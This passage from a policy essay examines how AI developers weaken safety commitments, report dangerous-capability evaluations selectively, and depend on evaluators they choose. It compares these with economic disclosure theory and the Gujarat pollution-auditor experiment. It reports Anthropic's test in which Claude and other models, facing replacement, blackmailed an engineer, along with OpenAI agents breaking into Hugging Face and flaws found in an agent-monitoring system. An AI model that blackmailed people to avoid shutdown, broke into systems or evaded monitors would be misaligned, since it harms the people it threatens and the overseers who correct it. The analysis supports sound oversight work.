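The last question matters most and is the hardest for outsiders to answer. A developer that comfortably meets a rule gains little by weakening it, whatever the timing. The third question is the easiest, but many companies make even that one difficult. A study by Stelling and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI found developers weakening commitments without a change log, so readers must find old copies and compare them line by line.

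Their finding about phrases like "may consider" points to a limit of the test, because a company doesn't need to rewrite a rule that already gives it discretion. OpenAI wrote in November that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. If the group reviewed none of them, OpenAI wouldn't need to amend the rule. Anthropic kept similar discretion when it said it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its policy doesn't cover.

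The change in version 3.0 is clear without the test. Anthropic said it was dropping a commitment it didn't expect to be able to keep on its own. This weakened the standard it had set for itself, but it made the change openly and before the deadline. The smaller changes are harder to classify.

The May 2025 exclusion of insiders does badly on three of the four questions. It came eight days before Anthropic announced that it had met the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic's reason is sensible, but it rests on how people might misuse a dangerous model, and the company didn't cite anything it had recently learned about that. Karnofsky's later account suggests that Anthropic was also about to miss the old rule, at least as some employees understood it, since he thinks protection against skilled insiders was unrealistic in the time available. The change does well only on the record, because Anthropic logged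 it, explained it and published a marked-up copy, although calling it "minor" understated it. This looks like goalpost-moving, even if the new rule was more sensible. Anthropic could have avoided much of the suspicion by saying openly, when it announced ASL-3, that it couldn't yet stop sophisticated insiders and didn't think it needed to.

The second case is the July 2026 change to the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. Its reason was that the threshold was meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating. The change took effect on July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the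 July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The timing is therefore suspicious, and Anthropic may have been close to the threshold. Its explanation is better than in the earlier case, because the question had come up as people tried to apply the definition. It recorded the change in the policy and devoted a section of the August risk report to it. It also had less to gain than a year earlier, since crossing the threshold no longer meant an automatic pause. Four months later, it announced that it had met the narrower definition. An honest mistake could explain the delay. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes a filing in which the company admitted that it hadn't always noticed quickly when its progress sped up.

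Anthropic's change to the definition looks more like a revision than a change made to avoid crossing the threshold, but the evidence is not conclusive. A reviewer with METR's access could check by applying the definition from before July 8 to the July models. If the models crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the change did more than clarify what Anthropic had meant.

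## Can outsiders learn what matters from a selective report?

A capability threshold is useful to outsiders only if they can tell which side of it a model falls on, and they mostly depend on the developer's own report for that. In the early 1980s, two economists showed that readers can sometimes learn almost everything from a report even if, as skeptics say, it includes only what suits the company. Readers who know the report is selective can treat an omission as a clue.

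### What readers should conclude from silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who know more about a product than their buyers do. Milgrom's main example is a salesman who can leave facts out but can't lie, either because the buyer can check what he says or because the law forbids it. Milgrom meant the argument to also cover a company trying to persuade its regulator.

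Suppose each developer's model has a safety score from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or say nothing. If nobody publishes, readers have to assume that every model scores the average, 50, so every developer above 50 does better by publishing. The developers still silent then average 25. Once readers realize this, every developer above 25 does better by publishing too. The average among silent developers drops to 12.5, and the process continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

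Algebra gives the same result. Suppose readers assume a silent developer's score is *a*. Developers who score above *a* publish and those below it don't, so the silent ones average *a*/2. The readers' assumption is correct only if *a* equals *a*/2, which means *a* is 0.

Now suppose readers assume that a silent developer scores 40, and nothing makes them reconsider. Developers above 40 publish. The other 40% stay silent and average 20, so readers think these developers' models are twice as safe as they are. A developer with a score of 10 gets credit for 30 points it doesn't have, and it will stay silent as long as readers keep assuming 40. The argument therefore depends on how suspicious readers are.

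Suspicious readers also give vague claims their least favorable reading. If a salesman says that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom's buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. Similarly, someone who reads that a model is below a capability threshold should assume that it is only just below, unless the developer gives a reason to think otherwise.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. For example, a developer might run ten comparable tests of its safeguards and highlight scores of 95, 92 and 90, knowing readers will look at only three. A careful reader can infer that the other seven scores are 90 or lower, but not how much lower. This reader isn't misled, but learns much less than someone who saw all ten.

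### Why AI developers can stay silent more safely

Milgrom's result holds only if buyers can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In effect, they must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card can't do that, because they don't know how many tests the developer ran. Milgrom left aside the case where buyers can't verify how many facts the salesman has, though he thought it was worth studying.

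The argument also depends on the seller knowing the product's quality. An AI developer may have no result to publish because it never ran the test. If some silent developers are hiding bad results and others never tested, readers can't fairly assume the worst about all of them, and those hiding bad results can be mistaken for those that never tested. A developer might even avoid a test so that it won't have to explain the result.

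Developers also sometimes have a good reason to withhold details. A detailed account of a test for bioweapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, so even a developer with reassuring results may leave parts out. Readers who assume the worst would then misjudge a careful company, but a careless one could give the same reason for its omissions.

### Are readers skeptical enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. If the theory were right, senders would reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

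In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The researchers also asked players what they expected of each other. Senders who expected receivers to judge silence generously withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld numbers, so senders benefited from withholding them.

The researchers found this lack of suspicion when receivers got no repeated feedback. People who keep finding out what was left out may become more suspicious, but readers of AI safety reports seldom find out, because they depend on a leak, a lawsuit or a later admission, such as Anthropic's about its unfiltered contractor chats.

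Professional reviewers may do better than players in a laboratory game, because they know the companies and can ask each other for help. The experiment is probably a better guide to how customers, investors and busy legislators read a system card. A specialist is more likely to notice that information is missing, but may still be unable to find out what it is.

### Results that don't support the conclusion

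In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reported their tests for dangerous abilities. His main criticism is that the companies published scores and declared that their models were not too dangerous, but usually didn't explain how the scores showed this.

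In its report on its o3 model, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, which implies that they couldn't yet do so. It gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 scored so well that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation, meaning that it could hardly measure further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. These results seem to suggest that o3 was dangerous. OpenAI may have had good grounds for thinking otherwise, but it didn't give them or say what result would have changed its conclusion.

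Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released with it, did not. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell which tests this conclusion depended on. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it could be less capable and still be dangerous.

He also found an omission by comparing two of Anthropic's system cards. In the Claude Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic said that one set of biology questions was saturated and that it no longer considered the set a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its new models were below the threshold on those questions but didn't mention its earlier doubts. Someone who read only the newer card would have found the result reassuring.

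Stein-Perlman also complained that companies underestimate their models because their tests don't draw out the models' full ability. A test may give a model one attempt and no useful tools, though a real user could supply the tools and keep trying. Google DeepMind, for instance, first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On some of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised the success rate from 5% to 100%.

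In one case, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a selection of AI research tasks, whereas METR had scored it at 0.51 on the same tasks. Anthropic said that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. Even if that is true, a reader still can't tell which score is closer to what the model can do. Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for anyone to study the problem systematically. His examples show that a company's score can be badly wrong, but not how often.

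A poorly supported conclusion can still be correct. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, even though Meta's tests didn't support that conclusion. He also thought Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, although the company hadn't said what score would worry it.

### Checking the reports against a standard

One critic may judge harshly or inconsistently, so it helps to compare the reports with a checklist. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used one called STREAM. It lists what a developer should tell readers about a chemical or biological benchmark, such as the number of questions, how the testers graded the answers and how well human experts did. All three had helped write STREAM, and they applied it to reports that the companies had published before it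 existed. Their comparison therefore measures how useful the reports were to outsiders, not whether the companies broke a rule.

The three researchers chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most tests, two researchers separately decided whether the company had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and then all three discussed the scores. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before deciding the final scores.

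OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19. But 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one company or another, so each could have improved its report considerably by copying the others.

None of the companies met the remaining seven. No report included an example question, a full account of how testers had tried to draw out the model's ability, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. The last gap also bothered Stein-Perlman. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI already set such thresholds internally and that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but neither company explained how the results would together lead to a higher or lower judgement of risk.

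Leaving out one detail can reverse the meaning of a result. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio later tested the same models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer:

| Version of the test | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
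|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. More likely, the easy version of the test could no longer show a difference between them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. It stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained the effect of a change it had made to a different test. So a company can mislead readers even when it is trying to be accurate.

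Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it had become good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, comparing the model with experts gives a very different impression of its abilities from comparing it with earlier Gemini models.

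OpenAI and Anthropic both published human scores for the virology test, so secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving them out. Companies have a better case for withholding questions about weapons. Anthropic gave readers results from 33 private questions on bioweapons but no example, so they couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or complicated planning. It could have shown one question with the name of the germ removed. STREAM also lets a developer withhold sensitive details if an independent outsider sees them and publicly vouches for them. That would give readers a way to tell a careful company from one using security as an excuse.

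### How much the critics could find out

Defenders of the reports can point out that these critics could hardly have made their criticisms without them. Stein-Perlman found the conflict between two Anthropic cards because Anthropic had published both. Reed and colleagues left out companies that had published no report on their best models, or too little to compare, so those companies avoided a bad score by saying less. The criticism therefore doesn't show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were more careless than the rest of the industry.

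A skilled reader can learn something from a selective report, but not everything that matters. By reading alone, Stein-Perlman could show that OpenAI's published evidence didn't justify its conclusion about o3, but not whether o3 was dangerous. Reed and colleagues learned more about Gemini because other researchers had measured human experts on the same tests. SecureBio had to run new tests to reveal the difference between o1 and o3. Outsiders had nothing to add on Anthropic's 33 private questions.

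The reports also seem to have improved. In 2025, Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had dismissed the danger of hacking without saying what score would indicate it, even though one of its systems had solved 70% of a set of professional-level puzzles. Eight months later, OpenAI gave explicit passing marks in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, much of what he had asked for. OpenAI didn't say that outside criticism had prompted the change, and it may have added the detail because it had a more capable model to explain. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports in general had become more detailed over time.

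### The transparency index

A broader measure gives the opposite result. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they tell the public, using 100 indicators that range from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

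The fall is partly a result of tougher marking. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated its indicators and set a higher standard for several of them. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But established companies' scores fell too. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Anthropic lost 5, Google 6 and Amazon 2. Part of the fall was a real drop in disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it disclosed neither.

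The index is only a rough guide to safety reporting, because many of its indicators concern other matters. A company could fully disclose its energy use without saying anything about bioweapons. Like the other critics, Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish the results of safety tests but gave limited information about their methods and too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

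No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its model's training data. A model trained on the questions may have memorized the answers. This would probably exaggerate the model's danger on a test of weapons knowledge, but it could make the model look safer than it is on a test of good behavior, which is the more worrying mistake.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to seek a high one. This is what we would expect if their readers notice extreme secrecy but forgive ordinary gaps. In the disclosure model, these are the readers who assume that silence means 40.

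Companies seem to disclose more when asked for specific information. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to fill in a report covering every indicator, and on average the companies released new information on 16.6 of them. In 2025 six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, didn't prepare a report, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. They may already have been more open, but the 2024 results suggest that companies keep some information private mainly because nobody has asked for it in a way that would make a refusal obvious.

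### The blackmail test

Companies sometimes publish results that the disclosure model predicts they would hide. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described testing Claude as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude read emails suggesting that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario so that Claude could only resort to blackmail or accept its replacement, and that Claude preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when they were available.

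News organizations around the world reported the result within days. No other developer had published a comparable test of its own models, so a reader could easily have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous. That reader would have treated the other companies' silence as better news than it was, the same mistake the receivers made in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment.

Anthropic tested that conclusion itself. In June 2025 it published results for sixteen models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its competitors' models had the same fault, but it also released the code, so others could repeat the tests.

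In this case, publication revealed a weakness that many developers' models shared and gave outsiders a way to look for it. It is harder to show that publication made anyone act more safely. Anthropic tested later Claude models on the scenario and reported much lower rates of blackmail, but its researchers knew about the problem before the public did and might have worked on it anyway. A later model might also behave well partly because it recognizes a famous test. No developer seems to have delayed a release because of the result.

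The case also shows companies that being open about test results can hurt them. For several weeks, only Anthropic got bad headlines, although its competitors' models behaved in much the same way. A manager at another company could reasonably have decided not to run such a test, or not to publish it. If reporters had immediately asked the other developers for their own results, those developers would have been less comfortable staying silent.

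### Does scrutiny make reports less selective?

Environmental reporting offers a larger sample of companies with a motive to report selectively. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied how 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries reported their environmental impacts from 2004 to 2007. They wanted to know which companies disclosed relatively harmless impacts and left out serious ones, which can make a company look open while hiding how much damage it does. For example, a chemical company might give exact figures for office waste and none for the pollution from its plants.

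Marquis and colleagues found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to report selectively, even though they had more to hide. This was particularly true in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to global norms about disclosure. The researchers attribute this to the greater attention such companies attract, which makes it riskier to present a flattering selection.

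This supports the defenders' claim that critics can make self-protective reports more informative. In a summary for a general audience, Marquis (2016) suggested that disclosure programs could adjust their requirements to the conditions companies face in different countries. By the same reasoning, AI reviewers might do more good by questioning a developer that few people watch than by adding another critique of Anthropic or OpenAI.

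The study can't prove that scrutiny caused the difference, since countries where companies face more scrutiny may differ in other ways too. A less selective report isn't necessarily fuller either, because a company that publishes nothing hasn't selected anything. The comparison with AI also has a serious weakness. To call a report selective, the researchers needed a rough estimate of all the damage each company did, disclosed or not. Outsiders can estimate a factory's pollution from what it produces and how much, but they have no comparable way to estimate the danger of an AI model.

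Checklists such as STREAM partly make up for this. They list the details readers should expect, which makes a missing human score or an unexplained threshold noticeable, although they don't show how dangerous a model is. STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Readers would need similar lists for hacking, deception or loss of control before they could treat a gap in a report on those risks as evidence.

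## Are the readers independent enough to judge?

A checklist can help a reader notice a gap in a report, but the reader also has to be free to point it out. The people who know most about a developer's models often depend on that developer.

### How readers come to depend on a developer

External evaluators depend most on access, because they can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation for *Audit Cards*, and some pointed out that developers grant this access voluntarily. A developer that dislikes a review can choose not to invite the reviewer back. Academic researchers may want free use of a company's models, and reporters want interviews. A regulator that can demand documents depends less on a company's goodwill, but may still need the company's engineers to explain them.

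Money and job prospects can also make a reviewer cautious. A firm that sells evaluations wants repeat business, and researchers or officials who take no money from a developer may still hope to work there one day. Moves like Holden Karnofsky's to Anthropic bring expertise into the companies, but anyone hoping for a similar job has a reason not to offend a potential employer.

A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement may reach a harsh conclusion and be unable to give the reasons. This mainly affects evaluators, and to some extent regulators who receive trade secrets. Journalists seldom sign such agreements, but they also have less access to information.

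The influence of shared social circles on readers' judgment is harder to measure. Evaluators, academic safety researchers and developers' safety staff often know each other, and people find it awkward to accuse a friend of carelessness. Reporters who cover the industry for years can develop similar loyalties to their sources.

Even a reader with no such ties may accept how the developer frames the question. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic shared the unredacted text, so the reviewers could also comment on the planned redactions. But Anthropic had already chosen the claims and most of the evidence. A reviewer who spends weeks checking whether an argument holds may never ask whether it covers the right dangers. Regulators face the same difficulty when the law requires each developer to write its own framework.

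Independence from a developer doesn't guarantee fairness either. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) sharply criticizes OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators. The magazine doesn't depend on OpenAI for access, but it discloses that its parent organization has sued the company.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much auditors' dependence on the firms they audit distorts their reports, and whether changing the terms of their work helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to file a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

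Under the system's rules, an auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

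The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved about half of the factories to a new system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
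- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system. One pollutant they measured was particulate matter, the fine dust and soot from boilers. The table gives the share of readings that fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

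| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings, and the new system cut false passes by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In Gujarat, at least, better incentives overcame much of the bias that earlier researchers had argued was psychologically unavoidable for auditors deeply involved in a client's interests.

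About six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest fall relative to how much readings normally varied. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. They also faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of roughly one factory in ten. Honest reports probably changed behaviour because factories expected the regulator to act on them.

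Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so they couldn't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of pay or checking. They expected the changes to depend on each other. An auditor who wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks the work, and a higher fee without checks encourages side payments.

### How AI evaluation compares

AI evaluation most resembles the Gujarat reforms in how evaluators are paid. METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. METR's money comes from individuals, philanthropic organizations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur* ("Anthropic lets six experts examine Claude from the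 inside").

A donor can replace a lost fee, but only Anthropic can provide access to an unreleased Claude. METR's website lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023 and marks twelve as partnerships with developers. The other three, marked as having no company involvement, all cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. METR could test any released model without permission, but it would then lose the early and internal access that makes its work valuable.

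Other evaluators have closer financial ties. Anthropic says that evaluators should have no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"). Yet it is working with Accenture as an evaluator, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Accenture seems unlikely to meet a strict reading of that requirement.

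Developers still choose their evaluators, which was part of the problem in Gujarat. When a developer chooses its evaluator, its staff also know roughly what the evaluator is likely to think, so they have less reason to look for flaws in their own argument. Few organizations can evaluate the most capable models, so assigning evaluators at random may be impractical for now, but a public body could still choose the evaluator.

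Outsiders can repeat some measurements on released models, as SecureBio did when it retested o1 and o3, but not on internal models. No independent team routinely repeats a random sample of an evaluator's tests. Rewarding evaluators for accuracy would be harder still. Laboratories can compare their measurements of the same dust, but competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and there is no agreed answer to settle it.

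### What evaluators disclose about themselves

Readers could allow for a conflict of interest if they knew about it. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Only three gave any detail on how the organization selected evaluators, their conflicts of interest or the contracts governing their work. Even those details were mostly about the people whose performance the testers compared with the model's. Only seven specified the evaluators' resources, such as level of access, computing power and time.

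Only three reports scored above zero for disclosing conflicts and contracts, and developers wrote all three. The three reports by METR, the three involving the British government's AI institute and the one by Apollo Research all scored zero. The study measured only disclosure, so an evaluator may have had no conflict to declare, but readers had no way to know. Of the 21 laws, policies and guidelines that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two asked for disclosure of evaluators' access and resources.

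METR has since become more open about its terms. Its reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 explain how the reviewers worked and what they saw.

### When a developer has to let someone in

Anthropic's policy automatically requires a full outside review of a risk report only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report also has serious redactions. Anthropic argued that broader review wasn't yet feasible because no well-established organizations existed to do it. GovAI's researchers replied that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them, and that in the meantime it would be "grading its own homework".

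Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so the first condition may apply to its next reports. Whether outsiders are then entitled to a full review would depend on how much Anthropic redacts.

Pressure for something stronger had been building since the summer's security incidents. On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication, which is sensible for a security flaw but also gives the company time to prepare its defence.

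The two companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, fearing for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Reuters, Mother Jones, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the evaluators' own announcements give the main terms:

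| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine human control | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
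| Transluce at OpenAI | Check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for dangerous behaviour that internal tests missed, and test the monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models during training and help correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

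METR has the strongest terms at Anthropic. The company can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the review that METR published on October 20.

OpenAI's terms are weaker. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and can limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes. However, it agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) ("OpenAI will bring in outside researchers"). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment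 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, narrower project on OpenAI's internal tests.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that there were no standards for such work yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to staff it hadn't approved in advance. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, reports both sides.

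Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also noticed that OpenAI justified the programme by citing its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and didn't mention the pledge. If the current terms are a first step, the criticism will matter less. Apollo's four months will probably run into March 2027, so the evidence from this first phase was still incomplete in December.

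Time also limits what evaluators can find. In August, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

Longer placements would help with this, but they could make evaluators less independent in another way. Someone who spends months sharing an office with a developer's safety team learns where the problems are and comes to like the people responsible for them. Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike these evaluators, a bank examiner works for the government and doesn't need the bank's invitation to return.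 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods, which address some of the risk from personal and financial ties.

### Unwelcome findings, and what might be missing

Reviewers who depend on developers do publish conclusions that those developers would rather not read. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating AI research. METR published this criticism even though it needed Anthropic's cooperation to do its work, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access.

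OpenAI reacted similarly. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The following month, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors. These two cases suggest that developers don't always drop a critical evaluator, though they can't rule out subtler pressure.

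The May review also didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out evidence it had relied on heavily. Anthropic had published only summaries of its internal tests of research ability, its internal monitoring for faster progress and a survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. Readers learned that the case in the report was inadequate, but they couldn't tell whether the missing evidence would have made it stronger or weaker.

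METR faced a related limit in its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. It also wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's account, the companies had no editorial control over the public version but could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. An evaluator working on those terms can publish an alarming conclusion but may be unable to give outsiders the facts they need to check it.

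A blocked review would be harder to notice than a redacted one. If Anthropic refused SecureBio permission to publish, the public might never learn what the reviewers had found. The number of critical reviews published is therefore weak evidence of how many were withheld. Developers could remove much of this doubt by listing every outside review they commission and saying which ones they blocked. Before agreeing to a review, evaluators could also insist on the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly, which Apollo negotiated.

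## Do published reviews raise standards across developers?

A developer's competitors also read its safety documents, and unlike outside evaluators, they don't need its permission or money. They can copy a practice they find useful, or notice that a rival did less without being penalized. Publication could therefore raise or lower standards across the industry, whatever its effect on the company that publishes.

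### How the frameworks spread

When METR first compared safety frameworks in August 2024, it had three to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve.

Some of this was imitation. GovAI notes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The companies' thresholds for biological weapons are also very similar. Anthropic's mentions people with an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI's mentions novices with "a basic relevant technical background", and that of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, mentions someone with only introductory experience of biology. These companies at least agree that they should ask whether a model could help people with limited training make biological weapons.

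But all twelve companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, whereas Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework. Making a promise in front of governments may have influenced the twelve as much as Anthropic's example did, although the companies that signed were probably more willing to publish anyway. Stelling and colleagues list six other companies that signed but had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Neither of those two had a framework by June 2026, two years after Seoul. Laws modelled on the frameworks now impose similar requirements on companies that would never have adopted them voluntarily.

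### Copying the form and copying the substance

The least demanding parts of safety frameworks have spread most widely. In METR's comparison, all twelve companies describe how they will update their policies, but only seven say they will try to draw out a model's full ability when they test it.

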